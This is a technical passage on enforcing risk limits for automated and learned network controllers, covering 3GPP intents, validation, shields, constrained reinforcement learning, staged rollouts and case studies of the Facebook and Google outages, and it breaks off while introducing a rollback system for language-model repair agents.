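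Suppose a network function runs as five pods and the budget requires four. To upgrade a server, a maintenance tool asks Kubernetes to evict the pods on it. If all five are healthy, Kubernetes allows one eviction, then refuses more until a replacement pod is ready. The engineers who wrote the budget do not have to know which server needs an upgrade, or when.

Kubernetes cannot prevent a hardware failure, but a pod lost to one still counts against the budget, so maintenance has to wait. The budget limits only evictions, so an administrator or script can bypass it by deleting a pod directly.

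The limit is easy to enforce because the software only has to count healthy pods, but the count doesn't reflect load. If the five pods are each at 70% of capacity and one is evicted, the other four rise to 87.5%. If they start at 85%, the other four would have to run at about 106%. The budget permits the eviction in both cases. Requiring all five pods to stay healthy would prevent the overload, but it would also block routine upgrades.

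A limit on the number of sleeping cells has the same weakness, and it also ignores which cells are asleep. Identical pods can replace one another, but cells cover different places, so switching off three cells can have different effects depending on where they are. In radio networks, this limit works better when combined with a limit on load.

### A risk intent for the night-time energy controller

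The intent below combines these limits for the energy controller and applies them to types of cell described in 3GPP's work on energy efficiency. 3GPP's *6.2 Solutions for energy saving* describes how a network can switch off a capacity booster cell, an extra cell in an area that other cells also cover. 3GPP's *3 Definitions of terms, symbols and abbreviations* defines a candidate cell as one that can take over the booster cell's coverage. In the energy-saving state, as defined there, some of a cell's functions have no power but the network can still control the cell, so the controller can wake it.

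The figures are invented. "Standard" means TS 28.312 has a field or measure for the entry, and "illustrative" means the operator and supplier would have to define one.

| Entry | Content | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Label (`userLabel`) | Night-time energy saving, north district | Standard |
| Purpose (`intentMgmtPurpose`) | Fulfilment | Standard |
| Time (`intentContexts`) | Every day, 00:00 to 05:00 | Standard |
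| Object (`expectationObject`) | Capacity booster cells in the district that candidate cells cover completely | Standard field, with 3GPP's terms for the cells |
| Energy target | At most 500 kilowatt-hours a night | Standard |
| Speed target | At most 5% of phones below 10 megabits per second | Standard |
| Side effect | Average radio load in candidate cells at most 85% | Standard |
| Service outcome | At most a 0.5% chance per night of missing the speed target | Illustrative |
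| Evidence for that chance | Use the 95% upper bound, and assume that at least 1% of nights have a large event | Illustrative |
| Reach | At most three cells asleep at once, and at most 2,000 phones moved by one action | Illustrative |
| Model uncertainty | Act only if the scope monitor's p-value is above 1% | Illustrative |
| Accumulated harm | At most 52 minutes of outages in the district in any 365 days | Illustrative |
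| Fallback | Wake all cells, except during a power cut | Illustrative |
| Escalation | Call the duty engineer if no plan meets every limit | Illustrative |
| Priority (`intentPriority`) | Below intents for emergency calls and customer contracts | Standard |
| Reports (`intentReportControl`) | Every morning, and immediately if the network misses a target | Standard |

Suppose the controller has three plans for an ordinary night. Switching off three cells has a 0.1% chance of missing the speed target, switching off four has a 0.4% chance, and switching off five has a 5% chance. The controller can choose the three-cell plan if the other limits allow it. The four-cell plan meets the 0.5% limit but exceeds the limit on sleeping cells, and the five-cell plan exceeds both. On the night of a concert, the estimates for all three plans may be wrong. If the scope monitor gives the unusual load a p-value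 of 0.2%, the fallback wakes every cell, even if the plans' estimated risks are low.

The entry on evidence prevents a supplier from meeting the 0.5% limit with an optimistic estimate. A new controller can collect the roughly 600 clean nights this bound requires only by switching off cells. The operator therefore has to accept other evidence, such as simulation or a supervised trial, and should specify which in the same entry.

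The intent uses a p-value for uncertainty because a raw novelty score depends on the monitor, so a threshold of 4 for one supplier's monitor may mean nothing for another's. A p-value of 1% means the same in any conformal monitor whose assumptions hold. With a 1% threshold and 20 decisions a night, the controller would have a false alarm about once every five nights, which is probably acceptable for one district.

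The 52 minutes cover all outages in the district, including those from a cut cable. A budget covering only outages the controller causes would be fairer, but somebody would have to establish the cause of each outage before the software could update the total. Counting everything is quicker, as with pods lost to hardware failures, and it makes the controller more cautious when the district has already had many outage minutes that year. However, the controller then loses savings because of faults it did not cause.

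Only the ordinary service requirements have standard measures. The standard entries alone describe an efficient network with good service. The illustrative entries define how much risk the controller may take to achieve it, but another supplier's software would not be able to interpret them without prior agreement. The energy target sets only a maximum, although the operator wanted to use as little energy as possible. Under TS 28.312, the software is expected to look for the best value below that maximum while protecting users' service.

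### What automatic validation can check

An error in an intent can remove a limit without any visible sign. RDF allows anyone to introduce new properties, so if an author types `icm:taget` instead of `icm:target`, the file is still valid RDF, but the expectation has no target. Martins and colleagues developed TIO-SHACL to find such errors before an intent management function accepts the intent. SHACL is a web standard for writing rules that RDF data must satisfy.

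TIO-SHACL reports properties that use one of TM Forum's prefixes but do not exist in the ontology. It also checks that each function has the right number and types of arguments. If the earlier listing did not declare `slowNightChance` as a metric, the validator would report two errors, one in `lastValue` and a resulting one in `atMost`. It would catch a misspelt `slowNightChance` in the condition the same way, because the misspelt name has no declared type. Other rules reject a condition placed directly in an intent instead of in an expectation. They also reject an intent with no function such as `allOf`, because the software would have nothing to evaluate.

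The team tested the validator on 67 valid and 66 invalid examples, and it classified all of them correctly. Because the team developed the rules and the examples together, this shows that the rules work as designed, but not how many mistakes they would find in real operators' intents.

Martins and colleagues also compared three programs that apply SHACL rules. One rejected 32 examples that were meant to be valid, because it required explicit types that the other two did not. All three agreed after the team added the types to 36 files. An intent that passes at one supplier could therefore fail at another, and declaring every type can reduce that risk.

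Validation took an average of 1.0 to 4.3 seconds per file, depending on the program. That is fast enough to check an intent when an operator submits it, but too slow to check each action of a radio controller that works in cycles of 10 milliseconds to a second.

Some of the most dangerous mistakes pass validation, because the rules check whether the software can evaluate an intent, not whether the intent matches what the operator meant. If the author writes `atLeast` instead of `atMost`, the intent requires at least a 0.5% chance of a slow night, and the validator accepts it because both functions take the same arguments. It also accepts a limit of 5% instead of 0.5%, or `anyOf` instead of `allOf`, which would allow a plan that saves energy and breaks every risk limit. TIO-SHACL also covers only the 15 modules of version 3.6.0, which do not include the TR292I security vocabulary.

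TS 28.312 has a separate check for whether the network can meet an intent. When ETSI's intent management function receives an intent, it can report which targets are infeasible and why. An operator can also ask it to find the best achievable value for one target while the others stay fixed, without changing the network. The operator could use this to see how a stricter risk limit would affect energy consumption. If the lowest achievable consumption is 480 kilowatt-hours a night with a 0.5% limit and 485 with a 0.1% limit, the stricter limit adds only 5 kilowatt-hours. If the stricter limit instead raises consumption to 600, the 500 kilowatt-hour target is no longer feasible, and the operator has to give up either the target or the stricter limit.

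Exploration only works for measures that the software supports. ETSI requires suppliers to make the supported targets available to operators, so before writing the intent, an operator can check whether the software accepts a limit on probability. If it doesn't, the operator has to enforce that limit elsewhere, for example in the component that passes the controller's commands to the network.

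## Keeping a controller's actions within the limit

One way to enforce a risk limit is to place a component called a shield between the controller and the network. The shield checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces any that would break the limit. Developers can also train the controller under the limit, so that it learns to avoid those actions. Several systems do both, because a shield can misjudge actions when its model of the network is inaccurate, and a controller makes mistakes while it learns.

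### Checking every modelled outcome

*Cognitive Admission Control* (2026), a design for vetting the actions of AI agents, contains a strict definition of a safe action. Let s be the state of the network as the checker knows it, q a proposed action, and Post(q, s) the set of states that q could lead to according to the checker's model. Then

Safe(q, s) ⟺ Invariant(y) holds for every y in Post(q, s)

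An invariant is a condition that must hold at all times, such as coverage everywhere in a district. The design also has a loss threshold, but it only separates consequential actions from minor ones, so an action that stays below it may still be unsafe.

This definition contains no probabilities. Suppose a sleeping cell fails to restart once in 10,000 attempts, leaving a gap in coverage. The energy controller is never allowed to switch that cell off if the model includes failed restarts, but the same action counts as safe if the engineers left them out. A chance constraint could allow such a rare failure, but it needs an estimate of the failure's probability.

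### Statesman

In a data centre, each rack of servers has its own switch, and a layer of larger switches links the racks to one another. *A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which one application shuts down a larger switch to upgrade its software, while another shuts down the neighbouring switch because that switch is corrupting data. Either shutdown alone is harmless, but together they cut off the racks that connect through those two switches.

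Their system, Statesman, ran in ten data centres of Microsoft's Azure cloud. It takes away the applications' direct access to the network. An application submits a proposed state, for example that a certain switch should run a new software version, and a checker processes the proposals one at a time:

1. It discards any part of the proposal that is no longer possible, for example because a link has failed in the meantime.
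2. It compares the rest with the target state, which contains the changes accepted so far, and resolves conflicts. Depending on the setting, either the newest proposal wins or the application that holds a lock on the switch does.
3. It builds a graph of the network from the latest measurements and applies the target state and the proposal to it.
4. It tests the invariants on this graph. If they hold, the proposal joins the target state and another component sends the commands. If not, the application receives the reason and can propose something else.

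Microsoft used two invariants. The first requires every rack to have a physical path to every other rack in its data centre and to the border routers. The second requires at least 99% of rack pairs to keep at least 50% of the capacity they have when all links work. Sun and colleagues wanted invariants strict enough to keep most services running but loose enough to permit upgrades.

A recorded case shows how the second invariant works. An application was upgrading a data centre in which four larger switches served each group of racks. Statesman let it upgrade two of the four at once, which left the racks with half their capacity. In the fourth group, a different application had shut down a faulty link between one rack and the first switch, so that rack was already down to 75%. Statesman still let the upgrade application take the first two switches together, because the first no longer carried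 that rack's traffic, but made it upgrade the other two separately. This slowed the upgrade, even though the application had no information about the faulty link.

Both invariants, like a limit on the number of phones moved, work without a forecast, but they describe only the physical network. Statesman excludes routing by design, which operators also use to keep customers apart, so a faulty routing change that stops two racks from communicating would pass its checks. Like a Pod Disruption Budget, the capacity invariant also doesn't account for load, so it lets an application take down half of a rack's links even when they are 60% full.

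The 1% exception also allows severe capacity losses at individual racks. In a data centre with 400 racks, each rack belongs to 0.5% of the pairs, so two racks could lose almost all their capacity without breaking the limit, as long as each still had a path to the others. An operator that runs emergency calls on those racks would need a separate invariant for them, which Statesman allows engineers to add.

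A new failure can also make an approved change unsafe, so Statesman retests the target state in every round and postpones any accepted change that is no longer safe. A round took 0.5 to 7.6 seconds in most data centres, and in the most complex one 99% of rounds finished within 11.2 seconds. Sun and colleagues advise applications to work in cycles of minutes, which is too slow for fast radio controllers.

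### Ericsson's shield for antenna tilt

Operators can remotely adjust the downward tilt of a base station's antennas. More tilt gives a stronger signal over a smaller area and less interference with neighbouring cells, but too much leaves some phones without coverage. In *Safe RAN control*, Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021) built a shield for a learned controller that can tilt each antenna up one step, tilt it down one step or leave it unchanged.

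The operator first picks a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". One of the formulas is

φ₁ = □(¬sinrLow ∧ quaHigh ∧ covHigh)

The formula requires that, at every moment, the signal is not weak relative to interference, quality (how little the cells disturb one another) is high, and coverage is high. The paper describes the formula more loosely, as a ban on all three degrading together, which would allow one or two of them to be poor. The shield enforces the formula as written, so an operator who chose it by its description would get a much stricter limit than expected.

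The tool then builds a simplified model of the network. It collects records from the controller's training in a simulator, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. A full state can contain 15 to 45 measurements, so the tool keeps only those in the formula and divides each into a few ranges. With five ranges per measurement, three measurements give 125 possible states, while 30 measurements would give almost 10²¹. The tool then uses the records to estimate the probability that an action leads from one simplified state to another.

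Next, the tool translates the formula and its negation into two Büchi automata, small state machines that each read an endless sequence of network states and accept it if it satisfies the corresponding formula. The automaton for the negated formula accepts exactly the sequences that break the limit. The tool combines this automaton with the network model into one graph, in which each node pairs a network state with an automaton state. It then searches the graph to find the paths that end in a violation.

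In operation, the shield blocks any action that, according to the model, has at least a 10% probability of leading onto such a path. For example, if 30 of 200 recorded downward tilts from a given state led to a violation, the estimate is 15% and the shield blocks that tilt. If 12 did, the estimate is 6% and the shield allows it. The 10% threshold is the risk limit in this system, but it is a setting of the tool and does not appear in the operator's formula.

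Nikou and colleagues tested the shield in a simulated city with 21 cells and 2,000 phones. For φ₁, the share of safe states rose from 76% to 81.6%, and the controller's total reward rose by 68.5%. They also report 639 unsafe states with the shield and 994 without it. The shield evidently reduces violations, but more than 18% of states were still unsafe with φ₁. A stricter threshold would probably lower that share. A limit cannot improve on the best possible controller, so the higher reward implies that the unshielded controller was well short of the best. The reward also partly measures coverage and quality, which the formula protects.

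Some formulas give a shield little to enforce. "Coverage will eventually be high" (◇covHigh) can still be satisfied however long coverage has been low, so the shield can only block actions that would make high coverage permanently impossible. Requiring coverage to recover within an hour would set a deadline. A formula can also be too strict for any path in the model to satisfy. The user then has to relax it, as Nikou and Orlić (2021) explain in *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control*, a shorter description of the tool. Users did this by trial and error.

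### Safe baselines and digital twins

A shield can also compare the controller with a method the operator already trusts. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) defines an action as safe if it performs at least as well as a baseline with acceptable performance. In the paper's system, learned controllers and baselines each propose a change of tilt, and the shield chooses one. The baselines were an existing set of expert rules and a model trained on past tilts.

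In one of the two selection methods tested, a neural network predicts the coverage, capacity and quality that would follow each proposal, and the shield picks the proposal with the best prediction. The shielded controller performed close to the expert rules from the start and soon did slightly better, whereas the unshielded one began with much worse coverage. With two baselines, the shield could select the better proposal for each state.

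The second way gradually hands control to the learner. The shield follows a baseline with probability k, which starts near 1 and drops by 0.1 whenever the average reward of the last two episodes is at least as high as that of the two before. This needs no predictions, but it does not check individual actions, so once k has fallen to 0.5, half the actions come unchecked from the learner. The formula never raises k, so if a software upgrade later makes the learner worse, the shield does not return control to the baseline.

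All of this took place in a simulator. The prediction network did about as well when Aumayr and colleagues trained it on data from a real network, but they warn that it is less accurate on unfamiliar data. The controller is also less reliable on unfamiliar data, so the shield may misjudge actions in the same conditions where the controller is most likely to choose bad ones. An operator also needs a safe baseline, and a baseline may be safe in only part of the network.

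A digital twin extends this kind of prediction from one cell to a whole network. It is an up-to-date model of the live network on which the operator's software can try an action before carrying it out. The graph in Statesman's checker is a very simple twin that contains switches and links but no traffic. If the energy controller planned to switch off four cells, a fuller twin could simulate moving their phones to neighbouring cells and calculate the load there hour by hour.

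The operator has to add a safety margin because the twin's predictions contain errors. Suppose the limit on load is 85%, and the prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. To keep the chance of exceeding 85% at 0.5%, the shield has to block every plan with a predicted load above about 80%. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the cut-off falls to 72%. A less accurate twin therefore leads the shield to block more plans that would have been harmless. Like the range around a load forecast, this margin fails on nights with an event the twin does not include.

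### Removing forbidden options before the choice

A shield that only blocks an action leaves the controller with nothing to do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes two remedies. A mask can hide forbidden actions before the controller chooses, if the actions are separate options. When the action is a quantity, the software can change it to an allowed value. In the book's example with a reliable link and a cheap one, the software raises the reliable link's share of traffic to at least 55% whenever delay or its variation gets too high.

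*Learning Not to Optimize* (Zhang, Aggarwal and Lan, 2026) applies the idea of a mask to a harder problem, in which a controller decides where to run the parts of a service and how to route traffic between them. The software generates several hundred candidate plans, too many to evaluate in detail, and narrows them down in four steps.

It first calculates how far each plan breaks the network's hard rules, such as the capacity of a link or the longest allowed delay. For a link, this residual is

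max(0, load − capacity) / scale

A plan that sends 12 gigabits per second over a 10-gigabit link has a residual of 0.2 if the scale is 10. The software removes plans whose total residual is above a tolerance. If none remain, it rejects the request or offers a reduced service. Otherwise, it keeps one plan from each group of equivalent ones, such as plans that differ only in which of two identical servers they use. It then removes plans that are no better than another plan in any respect and worse in at least one. Finally, it cuts the list to a fixed length, and a learned model ranks what is left.

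In simulated networks of 124 to 128 nodes, this method did better than the learned controllers that Zhang and colleagues compared it with. Three of the results were:

| Method | Utility | Size of rule violations | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 3.548 | 0.355 | 25.2 ms |
| Training with penalties for violations | 3.523 | 0.291 | 24.0 ms |
| Screening before ranking | 3.973 | 0.191 | 7.0 ms |

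The times do not include generating the candidates. Without the first step, violations on two of the benchmarks rose from 0.187 to 0.276, so the explicit check accounts for much of the benefit.

The table still includes violations because Zhang and colleagues measured them on the selected plan before a last exact check, which rejects or repairs any plan that still breaks a rule. The figures therefore apply to the plans the controller proposes, and customers should experience fewer violations. Narrowing the list also removes some good plans. On small networks, the method discarded 75.9% of the candidates and kept 90.8% of the near-best ones.

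The hard rules cover only the immediate effect of a plan. The paper puts long-term risk in a separate group of costs, alongside energy use, and limits only their average over time. To keep such an average within its limit, the controller has to learn how the effects of its actions add up over time.

### Training under the limit

Liu, Choi and Han (2021), in *OnSlicing*, trained controllers that allocate radio capacity, transport bandwidth and computing power to network slices. Each slice has its own controller, which acts every 15 minutes and tries to use as few resources as possible without breaking the slice's SLA. Let sₜ be the state in interval t, aₜ the action, r the reward, c the cost, T the number of intervals in a day and C the limit. The problem is to

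maximise E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], subject to E[ (1/T) Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ C

The reward is the negative of the resources used, and the cost is the shortfall in service as a fraction of the requirement. If a video slice needs 30 frames per second, an interval at 20 frames per second has a cost of 0.33. The team set C to 5%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has no place for the second condition, so the method turns it into a penalty. It subtracts λ × c/T from the reward in each interval, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a price for breaking the limit. Training alternates between improving the controller at the current price and updating the price:

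λ ← max(0, λ + ε × (average cost − C))

Here ε sets the size of each step. With ε = 10 and C = 0.05, an average cost of 0.08 raises λ by 0.3, and an average cost of 0.03 lowers it by 0.2. The penalty weight λ rises until the controller no longer gains by breaking the limit. The operator chooses the acceptable amount of harm and training finds the weight, whereas with a utility function the operator chooses the weight and the amount of harm follows from it.

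While the controller is learning, it may break the limit often, because it discovers the effects of actions by trying them, including bad ones. The update also comes after customers have had poor service, because λ increases only once the average cost has exceeded C. Liu and colleagues observed SLA violations of more than 30% while a controller with a fixed penalty was learning, compared with none for a set of rules.

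Even after training, the limit applies only to an average. An average cost of 5% over the 96 intervals of a day allows a complete outage of four intervals, or one hour, every day. Because E averages over many days, 19 perfect days and one day without any service also meet the limit. An operator that cares about single bad days could constrain the CVaR of the daily cost instead, but training would then have to estimate the CVaR from rare events.

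OnSlicing adds two protections for the learning period. Before a controller goes live, it learns to imitate the rules, so it starts with roughly their performance. During the day, the system hands control back to the rules if

cost so far + μ + η × σ ≥ T × C

where μ is the cost that the rules would be expected to add by the end of the day, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and η expresses the operator's caution. With 96 intervals and a 5% limit, the day's budget is 4.8. If the cost by noon is 3.0, μ is 1.0 and σ is 0.5, the learned controller continues with η = 1, because the total is 4.5. With η = 2 the total is 5.0, and the rules take over. Both μ and σ come from a neural network, so the protection is only as good as that network's estimates.

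The slices also share equipment, and their combined requests may exceed its capacity. Scaling every request down in proportion is simple but can harm every slice. If three slices request 50, 40 and 30 units out of 100, each gets about 17% less than it requested, and a slice that requested only the minimum it needed will miss its target. OnSlicing instead sets a penalty for using each scarce resource and raises it until the total fits. A second neural network adjusts each request in response to the penalty while trying to preserve the slice's service.

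The testbed had real 4G and 5G equipment, three smartphones and three slices, for augmented reality, video and remote control. Traffic followed recordings from an Italian mobile network. After training, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Resources used | SLA violations |
|---|---|---|
| OnSlicing | 20.2% | 0% |
| OnRL, an earlier learned controller | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Rules | 52.2% | 0% |
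| Optimisation with approximate formulas | 59.0% | 3.1% |

OnSlicing's violation rate during learning was 0.06%. OnRL could also fall back on rules, and the team had adapted it to account for the SLA, so a fallback and a penalty alone do not guarantee a good result.

These are some of the best results for learning on real equipment, but the time scale was artificial. The testbed compressed each 15-minute interval into five seconds. Training took up to 100 rounds of 1,000 intervals, which is less than six days on the testbed but would be almost three years on a network that acts every 15 minutes. Traffic habits and software would change in that time. The testbed also had only three phones inside a shielded cage, so it could not reproduce the conditions of a stadium crowd.

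### Learning from logs and in a sandbox

A controller can avoid experimenting on customers by learning from records of what the existing rules did. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to antenna tilt. The method counts how often each action occurs in each state in the logs. If an action occurred fewer than N times in a state, the new controller must use it there exactly as often as the old rules did. It can choose freely among the other actions.

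For example, the logs for one state might contain 900 decisions to keep the tilt, 80 to tilt down and 3 to tilt up. With N = 50, the new controller still tilts up in 0.3% of cases, and in the other 99.7% it takes whichever of the remaining two actions has the higher estimated value. This removes much of the optimiser's curse, because a chance overestimate cannot make the controller favour an action with little data. A very large N reproduces the old rules, and N = 0 removes the protection. Measurements in a mobile network vary continuously, so the exact same state rarely recurs and the method has to estimate the counts from similar states.

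The team reports a safe and improved tilt policy in simulation. "Safe" here means no worse than the old rules, which helps only if those rules kept the network within the operator's limit and the logs resemble future conditions.

*Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization* (2020) used logs from a real 4G network. When evaluated on that data, its learned policies outperformed the rules then in use. One of its methods gives more weight to actions the old rules rarely chose, to correct for how seldom they appear in the logs. If the rules chose an action 1% of the time, each record of it counts 100 times, so a few unusual records can distort the estimate. Vannella and colleagues caution that this approach depends heavily on the quality of the data.

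Recommendation Y.3172 of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes a sandbox as an isolated environment in which operators train, test and evaluate models before using them on the live network, with data from simulated or real networks. A controller can break the limit there repeatedly without harming anyone. But the sandbox is usually a simulation, so it has the same weakness as the emulator used to train Fugu. For this reason, OnSlicing learns on the network itself. A sandbox is a good place for a controller to make its first and worst mistakes, but the controller still needs a shield when it moves to the live network.

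### Wrong models, needless blocking and scale

A shield protects best when its model differs from the controller's. If a software upgrade makes delays appear at 70% load instead of 85%, a shield that learned from the same outdated simulator as the controller will still approve plans that allow 85% load. Statesman's invariants would work as before but would not catch the problem, because they do not use load. A shield that uses recent delay measurements could catch it.

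The two approaches also differ in how quickly an operator can change the limit. With a shield, an engineer can lower the permitted risk from 0.5% to 0.1% on the afternoon of a cup final. Changing the limit in a trained controller normally means training it again, because the limit is spread over the neural network's weights. OnSlicing is a partial exception, because its controllers receive the limit as an input and its switch to the rules uses the current value. However, a trained controller can plan ahead to stay within a daily budget, while a shield that checks one step at a time may let the network drift into a state where every option is bad.

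Like an unsuitable fallback controller, a shield that blocks too much can cause harm, for example by draining batteries in a power cut. Blocking can also mislead a controller that is still learning. If the controller proposes one tilt and the shield carries out another, the controller must not learn from the result as if its own proposal had caused it. Aumayr and colleagues therefore report the action actually taken to the learner, and OnSlicing excludes the part of the day that the rules controlled. A controller that trains behind a shield also gets no experience of the blocked actions, so it may keep proposing them, which makes the network dependent on the shield.

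A large network has too many combinations of settings to check them all. Each antenna in the simulated city has only three options, but 21 antennas have 3²¹, or more than ten billion, combinations. The learned tilt controllers avoid this problem by treating each cell separately, but two tilts that each look safe can together open a gap in coverage. Statesman gives each data centre its own checker, which works because a switch in one centre does not change the capacity inside another. Radio cells are harder to separate because every cell interferes with its neighbours.

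### The Facebook outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's head of infrastructure, wrote the next day that the cause was a command given during routine maintenance. The command was meant to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres, but it disconnected all of them. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

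An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which browsers use to find its websites, were set to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. This is sensible when one location fails, because users then reach a working one. With the backbone down, every location lost contact, and all the name servers withdrew. The failure also disabled many of the internal tools engineers would have used to investigate. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them further.

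The case matters for any limit that depends on a checker, even though it involved no learned controller, because the checker is also software and can have faults. If a controller proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions and a shield misses one harmful action in 100, one decision in 100,000 does harm, provided the two fail independently. If both rely on the same faulty map of the network, the shield may miss nearly all of those actions, leaving the rate close to one in 1,000.

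Operators can measure the second figure by regularly giving the checker harmful commands in a sandbox. If it stops all 300 commands in a test, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of commands of that kind. They can also have the network refuse any command that the checker has not explicitly approved. This protects the network if the checker crashes, but not if it approves a harmful command. Facebook's faulty audit did so much damage because the command it let through took effect across the whole backbone at once and cut the connections that engineers needed to reverse it.

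## Staged execution, rollback and human approval

A checker will sometimes approve a harmful action, as Facebook's audit tool did. Operators limit the damage by carrying out a change in stages and keeping a way to undo each stage. Some also ask a person to approve the riskiest actions.

### One change in four stages

Suppose the energy controller proposes a deeper sleep mode for idle cells, which saves more electricity but makes them slower to wake. The network has 10,000 cells with 300 users each, and the change has passed every check. The controller first applies it to ten cells, a trial engineers call a canary.

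It then waits a week, so that the trial includes a weekend, and compares the ten cells with similar, unchanged cells. Suppose 1% of calls dropped in each group before the trial. During the trial, a storm passes, and 1.6% of calls drop in the changed cells and 1.5% in the unchanged ones. The change accounts for only about 0.1 of the 0.6 percentage point increase in the changed cells, but a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of it to the change.

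The operator sets the rollback threshold in advance, for example a dropped-call rate 0.2 percentage points higher than in the unchanged cells. If the difference stays below that, the controller expands the change to 100 cells, then 1,000, then all 10,000, waiting and comparing the rates after each stage. Otherwise, it restores the old mode in every cell changed so far.

Ten cells may give too little data for a quick decision. If together they carry 2,000 calls a day and normally drop 1%, about 20 calls drop each day, and chance moves that number up or down by four or five. A rise to 1.2% adds only four dropped calls a day, too few to distinguish from chance. Over a week it adds 28 to an expected 140, or about 2.4 standard deviations. A hundred cells would give slightly clearer evidence in a single day, but would expose ten times as many users. Dropped calls come in bursts, so a real trial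 would probably need longer than a week.

### Blast radius

The blast radius of an action is the part of the network, or the number of users, that it can affect if it is faulty. If a fault stays within the changed cells, the harm is at most

H = N × (d + r)

where N is the number of users in those cells, d is the time it takes to detect the fault and r is the time it takes to reverse the change. Suppose the new mode leaves cells unable to carry traffic, and reversal takes ten minutes. The table shows the most service that users could lose, in user-hours.

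| Cells changed | Users | Detected after 30 minutes | Detected after a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 72,500 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 725,000 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 7.25 million |
| 10,000 | 3 million | 2 million | 72.5 million |

A fault that goes unnoticed for a day in a tenth of the network does more harm than a fault that affects the whole network for 40 minutes. Small stages therefore protect users only if detection is also fast.

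An operator can also use the formula to turn a risk limit into a stage size. If the operator accepts at most 5,000 user-hours of harm from one faulty change and takes 40 minutes in total to detect and reverse it, the first stage can include up to 7,500 users, or 25 cells.

### Faults that a trial misses

Suppose ten of the 10,000 cells have an old type of radio that cannot wake from the new mode. A random first stage of ten cells has a 99% chance of including none of them. The chance is 90% for 100 cells and 35% for 1,000. Missing this fault is fairly harmless, because even the full deployment breaks only ten cells. The operator can also choose the first cells to cover every type of equipment.

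Faults that appear only on rare occasions are more dangerous. If a fault is triggered only by a nationwide traffic surge, and such surges happen one night in 100, a seven-night trial has a 93% chance (0.99⁷) of missing it. After full deployment, the next surge then triggers the fault in every cell at once.

A delayed fault is easier to contain. Suppose the new mode slowly fills a cell's memory and crashes it after ten days. With a week between stages, only 100 cells have the change when the first ten crash on day 10. With one day between stages, the whole network has the change by day 3, but 9,000 of the cells will not crash until day 13. If somebody is still watching the first ten cells when they crash on day 10, the operator has three days to reverse the change on those 9,000.

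Other faults appear only at scale. If all the cells wake at five in the morning and reconnect through a central system that can handle 2,000 at a time, the stage with 1,000 cells succeeds and the next one fails. In *CAPA*, Liu, Scott and colleagues (2024) describe how Google regulates changes to its data-centre networks. They also warn that some problems appear only in later stages, and that "slow wrecks" can make service slowly but steadily worse during a rollout. In their view, gradual rollout does not improve safety unless someone or something closely monitors the network's health throughout.

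### Google's failures during maintenance

*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analysed 103 reports that Google's engineers had written about large network failures over two years. In nearly 70 cases, a management operation such as an upgrade or a repair was in progress on the part of the network that failed. The operation was not always the cause, and Google scheduled dozens of such operations in a typical week, so some probably coincided with a failure by chance. About 80% of the failures lasted between 10 and 100 minutes, while Google's target for its most important traffic was a few minutes of downtime a month.

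In some of the failures, engineers misjudged the blast radius. In one, the engineers meant to take traffic off two devices, but an error in a wildcard, a pattern that selects many devices at once, took it off hundreds. In another, engineers working on a power supply planned to turn off 30% of a data centre's switches at a time and expected to lose about 30% of its capacity, but they lost more than 50% because of how the power and network were laid out.

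After such failures, Google began to require two lists for large changes, one of devices to change and one of devices to leave alone, drawn from separate data sources. The software rejects the change if the lists are inconsistent. Each new feature also has a "big red button" that turns it off and restores the older one.

Google's staged rollouts can take several weeks. New software for the switches that connect racks of servers might go first to 0.1% of the switches in a small data-centre network, then to larger fractions, then to a larger network and finally everywhere. Engineers watch each trial for a few days or a week. This pace suits a software release, but the energy controller cannot wait a week before each nightly decision. It can apply the same principle in minutes by switching off one cell, waiting for new measurements and then switching off the next.

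Despite these practices, management operations have caused at least 58% of outages in Google's data-centre networks since 2018, according to Liu and colleagues. The recommended precautions were well known, but it was hard to make dozens of teams follow them consistently. Google therefore placed a software layer between the tools that plan changes and the equipment, and only this layer may make changes. It rejects an operation unless the planning tool has moved traffic off the equipment, and it blocks that move if too little capacity would remain. It also limits how many zones can change at once and can reverse some operations automatically.

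Total incident duration, adjusted for network size, fell by 82% over five years. Liu and colleagues credit most of the improvement to CAPA, Google's main investment in reliability. This before-and-after comparison has the weakness that the storm example illustrates, but the drop is large.

### The outage of June 2019

On 2 June 2019, a misconfiguration caused Google's maintenance automation to stop the software that controls the network in several locations. The maintenance concerned only one location, according to *Google cloud Fails during maintenance*, a summary of the incident. The automation should not have stopped that software at all for this kind of maintenance. Traffic flowed normally until routes between some locations disappeared, which greatly reduced capacity. YouTube's worldwide views fell by 10% and traffic to Google's cloud storage by 30%, according to Google figures that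 Data Center Frontier reported.

According to Google Cloud's incident report, engineers halted the automation at 13:01 Pacific time, but the network had already lost configuration data. They had to rebuild and redistribute it, and the new configuration began to roll out only at 14:03. Congestion had also disrupted the tools that would have shown them the extent of the outage.

A plan to start with one location protects the others only if the automation cannot act in them. Something other than the automation has to enforce that boundary, such as credentials that work in only one location. CAPA now blocks control messages between zones, with a few exceptions such as routing updates. If normal routing fails, border routers keep forwarding traffic along routes stored in advance.

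### Rollback as a guarantee

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, turn rollback into a formal guarantee for language-model agents that repair cloud services. One agent detects failures, a second diagnoses them, a third carries out repairs and a fourth undoes repairs that make things worse. The system measures the severity of a state s as

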